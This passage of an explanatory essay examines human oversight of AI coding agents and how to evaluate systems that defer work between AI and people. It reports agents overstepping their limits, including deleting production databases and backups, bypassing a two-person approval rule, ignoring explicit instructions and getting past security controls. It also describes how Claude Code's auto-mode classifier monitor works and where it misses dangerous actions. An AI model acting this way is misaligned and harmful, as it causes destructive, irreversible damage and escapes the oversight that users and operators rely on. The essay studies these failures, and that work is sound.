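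The most direct evidence that trust rose with reliability comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But staff at an AI company are unusual users, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Approval fatigue

Later evidence suggests that approving actions one by one was never very careful supervision, so experienced users who stop doing it may give up less oversight than the February figures seem to imply. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the actions were fine.

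An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands were no less dangerous later on, so testers seem to have become less careful. However, they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve from the start. The study also doesn't show what happens over months.

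Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. They seem to pay more attention to decisions about the work's direction than to each command in a long series, which gives some support to Anthropic's view of experienced users. Still, they may reject plans as a matter of taste, and rejecting many plans doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

If people who approve each action catch so few dangerous ones, switching to auto-approval gives up less protection than it seems to. That weakens the argument that experienced users have become reckless, but nobody has shown that their monitoring catches more dangerous actions than approving each one does.

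### Letting another model approve

Anthropic responded by delegating the approvals too. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system allows harmless steps, such as reading files or editing them within the project, without review. A separate classifier model checks the rest in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flags.

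The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system defers to the user. It therefore rarely defers to a person, whereas the old default did so constantly.

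Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that it was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% would still have got through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised Claude to overwrite the project's history.

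Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

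### Permissions that outlive their purpose

When someone grants a standing permission, they make a delegation decision once, and it applies until they withdraw it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A user may write such a rule for one afternoon of tedious work, and the agent will still have the permission months later on a more delicate job.

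Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between people and AI systems failed. In 44 of them, a permission had spread beyond its original purpose, and in 28 of those the agent was working with high autonomy. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access may have been appropriate for the engineer, so this could have happened without anyone misjudging the agent's reliability.

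Other failures were more common in the collection. Agents went beyond what the user had asked in 261 incidents, errors went unnoticed until they had affected other people or work in 152, and people could see the problem but had no time to stop it in 60. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often each failure happens, and one incident can count several times.

The last group shows that users can't always interrupt an agent in time. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even an attentive user with months of experience would have been too late, so a safeguard against such actions has to take effect before they start.

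Wang and colleagues also describe how supervision can lapse after a long period without trouble. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash. On that last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

### Failures that users learn to live with

People don't always become averse to delegating to AI after it fails. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases of an agent carrying out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted these cases into 23 categories, of which the most common were continuing to run without making progress (15%) and ignoring an explicit instruction (13%).

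Seventy-three experienced users then rated descriptions of these failures. The categories they rated most serious, such as bypassing a security control, were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Compared with people who had only imagined a failure, those who had experienced it rated it as less serious and easier to notice, and were more willing to delegate again.

This appears to contradict the 2015 experiments, but the participants still used agents often, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had given up on agents after a failure. Causation may also run the other way, since people who delegate more run into more failures. Experience may also teach people how to recover from failures. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the fix by hand, and from then on read every change before accepting it.

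Participants who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest better instructions or more checking, whereas those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Instructions are easy to change, but they are a weaker safeguard than permissions because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent can fail to follow them. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent could not have deleted the database without permission to do so.

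### Regret without an error

People can also regret delegating when the work is good. In Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. One task was to write and send an email to a professor. All 20 said the riskiest part was that the agent sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to preview it first. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused.

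The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. It was only 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have hurt their grade. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to be asked about the email because it couldn't be undone and reached someone else. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways. The agent only identified the assignment file and left the student to submit it, and the students also rated the email as the agent's least successful task.

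The students' trust varied from task to task, while the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their beliefs from one task to the next. These results are compatible if people form a general impression of an agent's competence but decide separately what it may do without asking. In that case, it would be better to set permissions for each type of action than a single level of autonomy. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. If that is right, previewing each one would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions. That is rare enough for people to read the previews, provided the agent can recognise which actions are irreversible.

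### What people want to keep

Some choices have little to do with how reliable the agent is. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do the task completely. Each person rated nine of the survey's 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving mental health, physical health or professional work.

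People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. The link with prior use is consistent with experience increasing delegation, but people who like automation are also more likely to have tried it. People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation. This matches Lubars and Tan's earlier finding about bedtime stories, and more experience with a reliable agent may not change their preference. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the other factors were taken into account.

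Those who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. About two thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration, nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, and many asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. The evidence that people want to stay involved is much stronger than the evidence that they want the final say, since only 9% of the answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. But nobody had asked about approval directly, and people may take it for granted until an agent acts without it, as one of the students who used OpenClaw did until the agent had sent the email.

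## How should a way of dividing work be tested?

Suppose an insurer has an AI that decides 92% of claims correctly and handlers who decide 80% correctly. The insurer trains a router to send 200 of every 1,000 claims to a handler, and the combined system decides 910 of them correctly. The AI alone would have got 920 right, so the router has made the results worse, although the insurer could truthfully announce that the system gets 110 more right than its handlers would alone.

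### Five comparisons

| Who decides | Claims right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Handlers alone | 800 |
| Random deferral of 200 claims | 896 on average |
| Learned router, deferring 200 claims | 910 |
| AI alone | 920 |
| Confidence threshold, deferring the 200 least certain claims | 930 |
| Oracle assignment | 970 |

The router did learn something, because 14 more claims were decided correctly than with random deferral. But this wasn't enough to make up for giving a fifth of the work to the handlers, who were less accurate than the AI. They got 165 of the 200 deferred claims right, and the AI would have got 175 right.

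When a router is compared with random deferral, both have to send people the same share of cases. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of how many cases people get with the effect of which cases they get. Wu and colleagues point out that when each worker's share is fixed, a policy that learns only the workers' average accuracy does no better in the long run than random assignment. The router's advantage over random deferral therefore measures what the router has learned about individual cases.

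The confidence threshold is the easiest alternative to set up, since it needs no records of the handlers' answers. Here it gets 20 more claims right than the learned router. It gets 10 more right than the AI alone, but uses 200 reviews. If a review costs 5, those reviews are worthwhile only if an error costs more than 100.

All these comparisons have to use the same AI. If the insurer installs the router in the same month as a new AI that is right 97% of the time, accuracy will rise by four points even with random deferral. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that gain to the router.

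### One number for every threshold

The threshold in the table defers 200 claims, but the insurer could have chosen any other threshold. Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want a single figure that covers every possible threshold. One candidate is AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones but doesn't account for how many answers are wrong.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, show how misleading this can be. They took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 photographs and turned 300 of its least confident right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because all the new errors were easy to detect. They recommended AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which correctly got worse. If $R(\phi)$ is the selective risk at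 coverage $\phi$, then

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(\phi)\,d\phi.$$

A different flaw of AURC is that it gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including those where the system keeps almost no answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100%, and that one error raises the curve well beyond that point. According to a formula by Zhou and colleagues, an error with higher confidence than a share $G$ of all predictions gets a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$, so an error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 6.6 times as much as one at the median. They also show that estimates of AURC from small samples are generally biased.

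Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose replacing selective risk with the share of *all* cases that end in an undetected error, which is $\phi R(\phi)$. The area under this curve is AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". It depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 \phi R(\phi)\,d\phi=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

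An error at the 99th percentile now counts about twice as much as one at the median.

The ten ranked predictions used earlier to explain selective prediction had errors at ranks 5, 8 and 10, so accuracy is 0.7. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21, and

$$\text{AUGRC}=\tfrac{4}{21}\cdot 0.7\cdot 0.3+\tfrac12\cdot 0.3^2=0.04+0.045=0.085.$$

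Averaged over all levels of coverage, 8.5% of cases end in an undetected error. The second term, 0.045, would remain even if the ranking were perfect, so bad ranking accounts for slightly less than half of the total. (Simply averaging the undetected errors at the ten thresholds gives 0.10. The formula gives less because it joins the points with straight lines, starting from zero.)

This table compares those predictions with those of two other invented systems. The last two columns give the lowest cost for ten cases if a referral costs 5 and the person is always right.

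| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Cost if an error costs 12 | Cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.085 | 27 | 30 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.115 | 22 | 50 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.170 | 35 | 35 |

The system in the last row is less accurate than the one above it and ranks its answers worse, yet its AURC is better. AUGRC puts the two in the right order. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on a standard set of photographs, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, mainly because of a few very confident errors among its 446. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised the method for correct answers. When they switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six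 datasets.

Comparing the systems by cost gives a different result from comparing them by either area. If an error costs 12, the second system is the cheapest of the three, although its AUGRC is worse than the first system's, because two referrals leave it with only one error. If an error costs 100, it is the most expensive, because its most confident answer is wrong and avoiding every error means referring everything. In that case AURC gives the better warning, because it penalizes confident errors heavily.

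An area is useful for someone developing a confidence score for many unknown users. An insurer that knows roughly what its errors and reviews cost should compare systems at the thresholds it would use. It also has to count its handlers' errors, which neither area includes.

### Routers that choose among language models

The largest tests of routing send each question to one of several language models, never to a person, and their results show how hard it is to beat simple baselines. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 20 small models to 11,480 questions from 15 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

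| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The best router beats the best single model by only 4 points, about a sixth of what the oracle gains, although it beats random choice by 23. One of the five routers did worse than always using the best model. Avengers groups similar questions and uses whichever model did best on each group, without training a neural network. It scores close to a rule that picks one model per dataset, so Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from distinguishing broad subjects such as mathematics and code. An insurer might likewise get most of the available gain from a rule such as "handlers take theft claims".

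They also tested 13 leading models from 2025, accounting for differences in price. Several routers, including the commercial OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model and didn't reliably save money without losing accuracy.

Newer routers seem to have the same limit. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers, most published between 2023 and 2026, on five benchmarks. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, the study attributes much of the gap between the routers and the oracle to the routers' failure to learn which model will get a particular question right. A simple rule that looks up similar past questions did about as well as more complex systems.

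The gap to the oracle is partly due to luck, though. If 20 models guess independently at a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time, and the oracle will be scored as correct. No router could learn to predict which model will guess right. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this kind of bias the "optimizer's curse" and corrects for it. The bias is smaller with two workers, but still large. If a person and an AI both answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, their oracle score is 75%. Repeating the questions would show how much of an oracle's lead is luck.

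Routers may be more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions. Two of them cut costs by about 35% compared with always using their best model, and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Another matched its best model's accuracy but cost almost four times as much. Commercial routers were not reliably better than free ones. Many routers also chose a different model when the researchers reworded a question or added typing errors. Any router that reads free text should be tested this way, because customers describe the same problem in different words.

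These benchmarks record each model's answer to each question once, then reuse those answers to test any router. This works because a model's answer doesn't depend on which other questions it has received that day, whereas a person's answer may. People's answers also take longer to collect. At two minutes per question, one person would need about 380 hours to answer all 11,480.

### People who know that the AI has passed a case on

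Two experiments have tested whether recorded answers predict what people do when a system defers to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers first ran an ordinary offline test on the recorded labels, in which individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time, the AI 97.2% and the oracle 99.4%. They then chose a rule that deferred about 1% of images, which would cut the human work from roughly 300 hours a month to at most 3. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

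They then showed 80 deferred images to 198 people online, choosing the images so that the AI was right on half. With no message about the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time, so the volunteers' average of 96.1% would have greatly overestimated their accuracy. The gap is probably mainly because the images were hard, though the participants also weren't the original volunteers. When people were told that the AI had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

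Showing people the AI's prediction without telling them that it had deferred to them raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI got wrong. If those effects hold for other mixes of images, the AI would have to be right on more than 63% of the deferred images for showing its predictions to help. The AI was right on a smaller share than that, which is why the system deferred those images.

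The second experiment had a more worrying result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld the predictions that were probably wrong and displayed "the model defers to you".

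The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. About nine in ten of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

An offline test would have predicted the first column, because it would have assumed that clinicians decide deferred cases as they do without AI. Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions caused. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. When the AI gave no prediction for one condition, they may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean that.

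The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work and 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. But the experienced group was small and differed in other ways, such as including more physicians.

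Telling people about the deferral helped with the photographs but may have done harm with the patients. One difference is that the AI deferred on whole photographs, while for each patient it gave its assessment of some conditions and withheld it for others. A third study seems consistent with the first. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about the delegation.

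The experiments with photographs and patients each took people about half an hour or less, which is too short to show how a way of dividing work affects them over months. A handler who receives only hard claims for six months may become an expert in them, burn out, or forget what an ordinary claim looks like.

### Answers that nobody recorded

Once a deferral system is in use, handlers answer only the claims it defers, so nobody knows how they would have done on the rest. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) work out what can still be learned by treating deferral like a medical treatment and asking how much it changes accuracy for the deferred cases.

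If the insurer also runs the AI silently on the deferred claims, the calculation is easy. Let $\tau$ be the people's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the AI's accuracy on the same cases. If the system defers $n_d$ of $n$ cases, its advantage over the AI alone is

$$\Delta=\frac{n_d}{n}\,\tau.$$

For the learned router at the start of this section, $\tau$ is (165 − 175)/200, or −5 points, and $\Delta$ is −1 point. The usual comparison of overall accuracy gives only $\Delta$, which can make a large effect on a few cases look trivial. On a set of social media posts, deferring the 10% best suited to people raised accuracy on those posts by about 30 points, and so raised overall accuracy by about 3 points. Deferring every post raised it by only 2 points. On photographs of galaxies, people did worse than the AI on the deferred cases when the system deferred more than 30%, and deferral showed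 no clear benefit when it deferred fewer.

Sometimes the AI's answers on the deferred cases are missing too, for instance because the owner won't share them with an auditor. The auditor can still compare cases just above and just below the confidence threshold. Suppose the AI keeps claims above 70% confidence. If it is right on 74% of the claims just above the threshold, and handlers are right on 82% of those just below it, the insurer should probably defer somewhat more. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, so that claims on both sides of the threshold are nearly alike. It also uses few cases, and most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were too uncertain to show an effect.

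Neither method shows whether handlers would do better than the AI on claims far above the threshold, which is another reason to send them a random sample of the claims the AI keeps.

Averages can also hide who benefits, so a hospital that sees only the overall result won't know to check for differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26 points for men, while the gains for women were smaller and could have been due to chance. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones, which is too strong because an uncertain gain isn't the same as no gain. To show that the benefit differs between men and women, they would need to compare the two effects directly.

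A change in the mix of cases is the easiest problem to miss, because most researchers split their data at random, which gives the test cases the same mix as the training cases. Wu and colleagues instead trained two image classifiers at different hospitals and tested the division of work at a third. An insurer could similarly hold back its most recent storm season for testing. It should also record accuracy for each kind of claim, so that it can recalculate overall accuracy for a month with five times as many hail claims.

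### A test in seven steps

1. Set the costs of errors and reviews, and decide who determines the right answer. It can't be the handler under test, who would then be right by definition. Jabbour and colleagues used several physicians who reviewed each patient's records afterwards.
2. Have the handlers and the AI separately decide the same random sample of claims. This gives the accuracy of each party alone and, by comparing their errors, the oracle's score.
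3. Fit the learned router on one part of the sample, and choose a simple confidence threshold on the same part.
4. Calculate how both would do on the rest of the sample, along with random deferral at the same rate. Write down the predicted result for each kind of claim and each group of customers before going further.
5. Run the best candidate with new handlers and new claims, and run whichever party is better alone beside it. Assign handlers to the deferral system at random and keep them in it for weeks, because someone who alternates between hard claims and ordinary ones isn't experiencing the real job. They should see exactly the message that they would see in normal use.
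6. Compare the live result with the prediction, separately for kept and deferred claims.
7. After launch, keep running the AI silently on deferred claims and sending handlers a small random sample of the rest.

The two-stage fact-checking experiment described earlier followed much the same order, and MASAI shows that a randomised test is possible even in routine medicine.

The test needs more cases than one might expect, because only cases where one party is right and the other wrong provide information about deferral. Suppose the learned router deferred 200 claims to handlers, who corrected 15 of the AI's errors and introduced 25 of their own. The estimated effect is −5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +1, so the router might be harmless. Four times as many claims would halve the width of that interval. To measure the effect as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth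 of customers, the insurer would need ten times as many claims overall or would have to sample that group more heavily.

The sixth step shows what to fix. Suppose the insurer predicts that the confidence threshold will get 930 of 1,000 claims right, and the live system gets 915. If the AI was right on 770 of the 800 claims it kept, as predicted, the shortfall comes from the other 200, of which handlers got 145 right instead of 160. The insurer could change the message, mix some ordinary claims in with the hard ones, or show handlers less of the AI's output, and then repeat the test. Until one of these changes works, letting the AI decide every claim would get five more right and take none of the handlers' time.
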